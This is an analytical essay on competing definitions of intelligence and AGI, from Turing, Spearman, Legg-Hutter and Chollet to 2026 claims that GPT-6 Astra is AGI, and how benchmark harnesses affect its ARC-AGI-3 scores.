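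As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown in a dish. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. They infer that living tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole living body. A simpler explanation is that the dish held only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a rat's brain, with none of the brain's structure.

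Their subject is consciousness, and they allow that an artificial system with the right physical organisation might have it. Whether a machine could match people at cognitive tasks is a separate question, and their own thought experiment is consistent with a machine doing so. They describe a "zombie mouse" that avoids predators and finds food exactly as a real mouse does, but has no experiences and no stake in the outcome. If having something at stake were necessary for intelligent behaviour, the zombie would eventually behave differently from a real mouse.

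## What is intelligence, and why is there no agreed definition?

A zombie mouse that behaves exactly like a real one is just as intelligent if intelligence is the ability to do certain things, but it may not be intelligent at all if intelligence also requires the right inner process. Psychologists have never agreed on what the word means, even for people. In 1923 Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition is more reasonable than it sounds for comparing people, but it doesn't help with machines until someone decides which tests to use.

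### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If judges can't reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. The only evidence is conversation, so the machine's internal workings don't matter.

Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. He imagined one that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and only looks up the next line. Nobody could build it, since even conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 would need 10³⁰⁰ entries. If it existed, it would pass the test, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

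A machine could be intelligent without passing the Turing test, because one that knew far more than any person would have to hide the fact to pass. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a judge who mistook a human contestant for a machine, reasoning that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Hardly anyone concluded that GPT-4.5 had general intelligence, so most researchers evidently want evidence of something other than the ability to pass for a person.

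### The general factor

Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is also likely to be better than average at picturing how a shape looks when rotated. Spearman called the single factor that best accounts for these correlations g, for "general intelligence". If a vocabulary test correlates 0.8 with g, a shape test correlates 0.7 with g, and nothing else links the two tests, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each other.

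Later psychologists added levels below g. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. The modern Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. There are more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

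The evidence for g consists of differences between people. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g, though nobody would be less able. g is also not a mechanism. Steven Pinker compares it to horsepower, which is a real property of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. So even if g is well established, an engineer can't learn from it what to build, or whether a machine's score on a vocabulary test is evidence of its other abilities.

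### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs and computer programs. The common core they found in psychologists' definitions was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and its total in any one environment is at most 1.

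There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight.

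The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

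Legg and Hutter's definition fits some common judgments. A chess computer scores very low because it can only play chess, while a simple program that remembers which actions paid off scores higher. Block's table would score well if it covered enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about what an agent can do. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a usable estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

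A more serious problem is the choice of reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with K = 2 and a card game with K = 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Then

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.228

B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.156

Programs that are short in one programming language can be long in another, so a different reference machine could swap the two values of K:

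| | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| Second machine | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.266 |

B is now about five times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They pointed out that such a change alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple reference machines. But a three-bit change in K was enough to reverse the order of A and B.

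Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a program can produce, including doing nothing, some choice of reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that copies an ordinary mixture of environments until the agent departs from the chosen behaviour, and then gives no further reward.

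The same trick can give a low score to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first move means it never receives any reward, while any other first move leads to full reward. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99.

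Such machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test for a natural one. Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation never gives a stable answer. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid basing intelligence on any particular culture or species. Their formula doesn't depend on what people are good at, but someone still has to decide which environments count as simple.

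### Learning as the measure

The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". François Chollet, an AI researcher, developed a similar idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In his view skill is only the output of intelligence. Intelligence itself is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, plus its experience, into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Without the technical details, his measure is

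intelligence ≈ (skill gained × how unfamiliar the task is) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game, and each starts with built-in knowledge worth 10 hours of practice. If one needs 90 hours of actual practice and the other needs 990, the first is ten times as intelligent, as far as this game goes. AlphaGo Zero would score poorly, since it needed millions of games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. To test for this kind of intelligence, Chollet published a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples.

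LeCun similarly says that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without training for it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026).

This explains why a quick child can seem brighter than a slow adult who knows more. But some intelligent people hardly learn at all. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly more than before the operation. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that a machine can also be intelligent after it has stopped learning, even though it then has no learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, sensibly treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence, but probably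 not all there is to it.

Comparing people and machines on Chollet's measure is also hard, because nobody knows how much knowledge evolution built into a baby's brain.

Legg and Hutter object to making another kind of efficiency, getting results with little computing power, part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

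### Work, profit and levels

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, the evidence for AGI comes from offices and factories rather than test results. This suits a company that sells labour-saving machines, but it means that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the economy as well as on what the system can do. Roughly three-quarters of American workers were in farming in 1800, so a system that could run a farm by itself but couldn't read would have come close to qualifying then.

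OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They are right, but a contract needs a condition that lawyers can check, and profit is easier to check than intelligence.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, treats performance and generality as separate scales. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, which has six levels of performance, from no AI at level 0 to superhuman at level 5, where a machine outperforms everyone. A level 4 system, or "virtuoso", does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, is a virtuoso only at chess. DeepMind put ChatGPT at "emerging",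 the lowest level of general AI, because it could do many things about as well as an unskilled person.

Using two scales avoids the common confusion of performance with generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), whereas the first large language models were general but not very good. Placing a machine on the generality scale requires a list of tasks. DeepMind's researchers try to provide the basis for one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

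### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, leaving out physical and sensory ones such as touch and smell. The 33 co-writers include Bengio and Marcus, who disagree about a good deal else. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10%:

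| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

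The individual tests are often simple. To test memory storage, for instance, an examiner might ask the machine to recall a grocery list from an earlier session. Both models scored zero, because conversations did not change their weights. Long prompts and search engines partly make up for this. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can make a system look more general than it is.

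The profile is more useful than the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A machine with no long-term storage could still score 90%, although it would forget each day's work. Molaison could not have scored much above 90% either, and he needed care for the rest of his life. The total also depends heavily on how one combines the parts. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning would give GPT-5 36 out of 40, or 90%. Multiplying the ten scores, on the grounds that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, would give it zero.

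*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with taking its list of abilities from a theory that its designers can't change to suit themselves. But the designers chose the weights and how to adapt the human tests, and they don't specify whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when prompted. The choice of abilities also means that a deafblind professor would lose at least 20 points for vision and hearing, though nobody would call her less than generally intelligent.

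Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sets a much higher standard than Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask whether a machine can match one educated person. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* (February 2026), he wants AGI to show all human cognitive abilities, including creativity and long-term planning. He proposes training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every person would fail this test, which would require a machine to match the best that anyone has done.

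### Why the definitions disagree

In everyday life, people rarely have to choose between these definitions. A good doctor performs well, learned medicine reasonably fast, and reasons about cases in a way that other doctors can follow. We call her intelligent for all three, and seldom notice that they are separate things. But a machine can have one without another. AlphaGo Zero performs well but did not learn efficiently, and Block's table would perform well without any recognisable thought.

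Correlations between test scores also obscure the differences. Physicists could agree on what temperature was partly because mercury and alcohol thermometers gave similar readings. Similarly, people who do well on one standard intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn a lot about someone from a few puzzles. But Legg and Hutter warn that a program that solves the same puzzles might be a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions and useless for anything else.

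Language models are less extreme than that. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared several hundred of them and found that models good at one kind of test tended to be good at others. This pattern resembles g, but it may simply reflect the amount of computing used in training, since models' abilities rise together as that amount increases. Individual models' abilities are still very uneven by human standards. For example, no educated adult combines GPT-5's ability in mathematics with its inability to remember the previous day.

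Abilities can also be connected differently in people and in language models. Brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave the ability to do arithmetic or play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language models don't separate abilities this cleanly, so mastering language gives them an open-ended range of other abilities. If he is right, a language test is better evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A psychologist would have to test a patient's reasoning separately.

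People want definitions of intelligence for different reasons. An investor needs to know what work a machine will do. A regulator may care more about one dangerous ability than about the average of ten abilities, and a psychologist wants a concept that explains human behaviour. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that many people who build AI see intelligence very differently from those who study it in people and animals.

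More research could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether one ability predicts another in machines, but not which abilities an investor or a psychologist ought to care about.

### Is "general intelligence" a coherent idea?

Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, apart from the psychometric factor g. He defines intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in an environment. The same basketball move can be clever if a player wants to win and stupid if he has taken a bribe to lose. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects engineers to build better and better gadgets, but never one that solves every problem.

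His definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, except that they add up an agent's success over many environments and he sees no reason to. But whether one mechanism can serve many goals is an empirical question, and the answer seems to be yes. The same human brain can learn to play basketball, practise law and look after a baby. This requires only abilities, such as memory and planning, that are useful for many purposes.

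LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of the brain. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and reports his example of the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave each eye. Treat each fibre as on or off, and consider all the ways of giving a yes-or-no answer to every possible pattern. With two fibres there are four patterns and 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer them. With n fibres the number is

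2^(2ⁿ)

For a million fibres, the exponent alone has about 300,000 digits. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and each can take about 1,000 different strengths, or 10 bits' worth, then there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ possible brains, an exponent with only 17 digits. A brain can therefore learn almost none of the possible ways of responding to what it sees. Yampolskiy agrees that people are not general, if general means able to learn anything that any other agent can learn.

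The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to go further. If every possible problem counts equally, no method for searching or learning is better than any other. For example, if a learner has seen 0, 0 and the sequences 000 and 001 are equally likely, either guess about the next digit is right half the time. The same holds for longer sequences, so a learner that expects patterns to continue does no better, averaged over all possible sequences, than one that expects them to break.

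Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't count every problem equally. This is correct, but the ranking of agents then depends on the weights, which is the same trouble as with the reference machine. If every problem counted equally, no agent would be more intelligent than another, so an agent can be intelligent in general only if there is some limit on the problems that count.

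That limit need not be very narrow. Nearly all of the possible responses in LeCun's argument have no pattern, and no one has any use for them. In December 2025, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that people had invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. According to Geeky Gadgets' *The AGI Debate That's Currently Dividing Google & Meta*, both men accept that AGI would not solve every problem.

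Hassabis has the stronger argument. A general store doesn't stock everything, and people who hope for AGI, or fear it, mostly have in mind a machine that could do the range of things people do. LeCun is right that "general" can't mean "unlimited", and right to question treating human abilities as the natural boundary. But the idea of general intelligence can still be coherent when its boundaries are vague.

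LeCun's own replacement for AGI supports this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes dropping AGI in favour of a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important we do, and can also take on tasks we can't do. Most people would consider such a system extremely general. The proposal replaces the question of what counts as general with that of what counts as important, which people will also disagree about.

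### What connectionists and classicists would choose

A theory of how people think makes some definitions of intelligence more attractive than others. Connectionists explain the mind by how it learns, so Chollet's and Woodrow's emphasis on acquiring skills should suit them. They would also be comfortable with definitions based on performance, which don't require the system to use symbols internally. A connectionist who also expects AGI soon has a reason to prefer the performance definitions, because today's networks do much better on performance than on learning efficiency.

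A classical theorist is likely to care more about the inner process, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did when they asked why thought is systematic. Such a theorist will see Block's table as a warning and will want tests that combine familiar parts in new ways, because those are harder to pass by memory alone.

Universal intelligence also appeals to classicists because it gives more weight to environments with short programs, and a program is a symbolic expression. If people think in a language of thought, the simplest hypothesis may be the one that takes the shortest sentence to state in that language. The choice of reference machine then resembles the choice of basic symbols for the language. A connectionist could object that some patterns that a network learns easily, such as the look of a face, would take a very long program to describe.

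Chollet's definition emphasizes learning, which suits connectionists. It also counts built-in knowledge separately, so classicists can ask how much structure a learner started with.

A theorist could also build a theory into the definition of intelligence. If intelligence requires classical symbols by definition, a network without them can't be intelligent, whatever it can do, and no experiment could show otherwise. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon avoided this in 1976, though they were among the strongest believers in symbols. They described general intelligence as behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They treated the claim that only a symbol system could produce such behaviour as a separate hypothesis, which evidence could refute.

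## Can a claim of general intelligence be judged without an agreed definition?

Newell and Simon could test their hypothesis because they had first defined intelligence. In 2026 several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived, most of them without defining intelligence. The most careful case appeared in a February comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks.

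### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and his co-writers start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It needs breadth, meaning abilities in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

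1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We know this from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
4. Current language models do at least as well as many people whose intelligence nobody doubts.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Johnson describes the three levels into which they sort the evidence for step 4. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because almost nobody would meet it.

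They also answer several objections. They argue that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories. Nor, in their view, does lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They also think a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, as the Oracle of Delphi would have been if it had given accurate answers whenever someone asked. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

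The chess answer works only for someone who already defines intelligence as performance. For Chollet, who defines it as efficient learning, the player who needed one year is the more intelligent of the two. The philosopher Daniel Story found a similar problem with the answer about bodies. The comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, then calls it human-centred bias when a critic points out that people can control their limbs. The definition could leave out physical skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but choosing that definition would not show anything new about machines.

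### Can behaviour distinguish intelligence from imitation?

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects definitions of intelligence based on "cognitive tasks". He argues that the term usually means tasks that require intelligence, which makes such definitions circular. He also considers them too broad, just as defining gold as a yellow metal wouldn't let a miner prove that he hasn't dug up pyrite. Feser would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from this ability but isn't the same thing.

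He compares AI to stage magic. We know that Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however good the show, because sleight of hand can produce only the appearance of it. Like Searle, he argues that computers respond only to the form of symbols, not their meaning, so they can produce only the appearance of intelligence. In his view, more data or better algorithms would only make the illusion more convincing.

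Feser is right that the informal definition can't settle the dispute. But chemists can distinguish gold from pyrite by how samples behave in tests, such as weighing them in water or adding acid. One of his readers asked whether there was anything computers could never do because they lack intelligence, but the essay doesn't name anything.

Feser treats failures as evidence when he says that people can often trip up AI programs and so reveal that the programs don't understand what they are "saying". But if failing a test is evidence against understanding, passing it must be evidence for understanding. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a program understands a subject, and we expect it to fail a certain test half the time. If failing would lower our estimate to 10%, passing must raise it to 30%, because the two possible estimates must average 20%. Feser could reply that the chance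 was zero from the start, for conceptual reasons, but then the failures wouldn't be evidence either.

The comparison with magic has the same problem as Searle's room, because neurons also respond only to physical signals. Feser, who has written a book defending the immortality of the soul, is unlikely to accept that neurons alone account for understanding, but readers who do accept this have no reason to accept the comparison.

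Careful experiments can sometimes expose an imitation. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Melanie Mitchell, who wants to test AI with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. She discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. By studying behavior alone, Pfungst found that Hans had been watching people's posture to tell when to stop tapping.

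### Should we judge people and machines alike?

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that factories have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we are right to infer intelligence more readily from a person's answers than from a machine's, because we know that engineers built the machine to give such answers. This weakens step 3 because the evidence from a machine has to be stronger, but it doesn't show that no amount of evidence could be enough.

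In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) contrasts brains with language models. Nobody fully understands how brains produce behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this already explains what the models do, without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can account for.

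No physical system could pass that test once scientists understood how the system worked. People would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The description "it predicts the next token" is also incomplete. It identifies what the training rewarded but doesn't explain how a model solves a logic puzzle, which is why McCoy and colleagues had to run experiments to find out.

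Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that test scores are poor evidence of generality because developers train for the tests. They cite an experiment in which language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident. This is a good reason to doubt that the models judge sources as people do. It is also another difference that showed up in behaviour once the experimenters looked beyond the final answers.

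Marcus and his colleagues also accuse Chen and his co-writers of weakening a term that originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" as a book title in the early 2000s. A few years later, the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had already used the term in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant machines that could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation, so the economic meaning is at least as old as the one Marcus and his colleagues want to protect.

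### "AGI has arrived"

On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". Huxiu reports that when one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. In an interview soon afterwards he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

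Earlier in the year, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman had said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". This is hard to count as a successful forecast, because he both made the prediction and decided that it had come true, without saying what would have proved him wrong.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that the same post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and another 400,000 on the way. It was his second such announcement of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Between the two announcements, he called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again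 declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has links to the research community that adopted the term "AGI", published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra helped check it.

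UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports Marcus's objection that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence. Two early champions of AGI, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, weren't satisfied either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel's first complaint is an odd one, since AGI only has to match people, but Bach's is the same as Chollet's point about efficiency.

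People can agree on every fact about a borderline case and still disagree about what to call it. Biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive, for example, but that doesn't prove that viruses aren't alive. Huxiu argues that AGI hasn't arrived because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had, but continued disagreement doesn't prove that either.

### One model, two scores

The most informative evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from Chollet's ARC Prize foundation. The test is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with the number people take, so solving a game by trying everything earns little.

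ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results, because the foundation connected the model to the games through two different pieces of software, or harnesses. It also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
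| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the list got too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. The second harness keeps the reasoning and condenses old material instead of deleting it. With Astra, the standard harness still relied on notes that the model chose to keep.

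The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement. The headline overstates the harness's role, since memory alone did not help Sol as much. On the public games, OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to only 38.3%.

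Which of Astra's scores is right depends on whether we count the memory software as part of the machine. One argument for the higher score is that nobody would test a person by wiping their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize, however, thinks an AGI should manage with its own notes, and it wants a neutral setup for comparing companies. Both positions are reasonable, and we can't use a definition of AGI to decide between them unless it says whether the memory software is part of the system.

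With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

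### Five verdicts on Astra

With published results alone, we can try Astra against five of the definitions:

| Standard | Published evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-writers: almost all cognitive tasks, about as well as an individual person | Stronger than the models they had already accepted | Yes |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Beats typical players at unfamiliar games | Unknown beyond the games |
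| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches an educated adult in ten abilities | No published score | Unknown, but no if it still can't store long-term memories |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a test of computer use, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels: range and quality of performance | No published rating | At least "emerging"; higher levels unknown |

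Astra clearly meets only one standard for general intelligence, and its proposers thought weaker models had already met it. Astra's launch therefore changed nothing under that standard. If Huang and Brockman thought it did, they must have had a different standard in mind.

The second row is less favourable than it looks. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in a game, but Chollet's formula also divides by everything the player knew or practised beforehand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games were in Astra's training data, so the result doesn't show whether it learned quickly or needed to learn very little.

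The fourth row needs evidence from workplaces, and there isn't much. Huxiu reports that a San Francisco shop an AI ran by itself lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. But the shop opened well before Astra was released, so its losses don't show how Astra would do.

Sources can disagree even about what a published verdict was. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says that Meredith Morris and her colleagues, who devised DeepMind's levels of AGI, rated leading language models as "emerging" AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that they called such systems competent but narrow, and not AGI at any level. The first account matches DeepMind's rating of ChatGPT. Newer models also do not score higher under every definition. *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, June 2026) described a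 test of abstraction and prediction on which some newer models did worse than older ones.

### Choosing a test in advance

The obvious remedy is to agree in advance on a test that both critics and enthusiasts would accept, as Briggs wants in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. He was replying to the investment firm Sequoia, which had defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". He thinks even a simple statistical model could meet that definition, since it works out answers for cases that were not in its data.

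Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have come closest to doing this. They published ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, so almost every human would fail the test. But the list is public and predates Astra, and the result could go against either of them.

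A fixed test makes a claim of general intelligence refutable, but it doesn't make the claim important, since a machine could pass all ten tasks and still be unable to run a shop. Developers can also train for any test they know about. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs to prove that it thinks. New test material helps with this, as long as it measures the same ability as the old material.

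Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Microsoft chose a simpler solution, replacing the clause in their contract that depended on AGI with a fixed term.

### Treating intelligence like life

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life either. They work with a cluster of features, such as metabolism, growth, reproduction and heredity, and most living things have most of them. A mule is alive although it can't reproduce. A virus has genes and evolves but has no metabolism of its own, and biologists can study it without deciding whether it is alive.

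*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, takes this view of intelligence. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. On this view, once we have said that Astra solves research problems in mathematics and does not learn permanently from its work, there may be no further fact about whether it is AGI.

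This is probably the most accurate account of how people use the word, but a cluster is useful only if its features tend to occur together. Anyone who learns that something in a pond is alive can expect it to grow, feed and have ancestors. Human abilities also tend to occur together, but machine abilities do so much less. Calling a machine generally intelligent because it has most of the features is therefore risky, since it may lead people to assume the machine has the rest.

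### Dropping the word

Salvaggio would rather describe what machines do. A model that passes a law exam behaves as if it knows the law, and the useful question is which legal tasks we can trust it with. Forecasters can likewise predict particular abilities, such as completing software tasks of a given length by a certain date. Both sides can get such predictions wrong, as the sceptic who doubted that language models would produce new proofs may have done.

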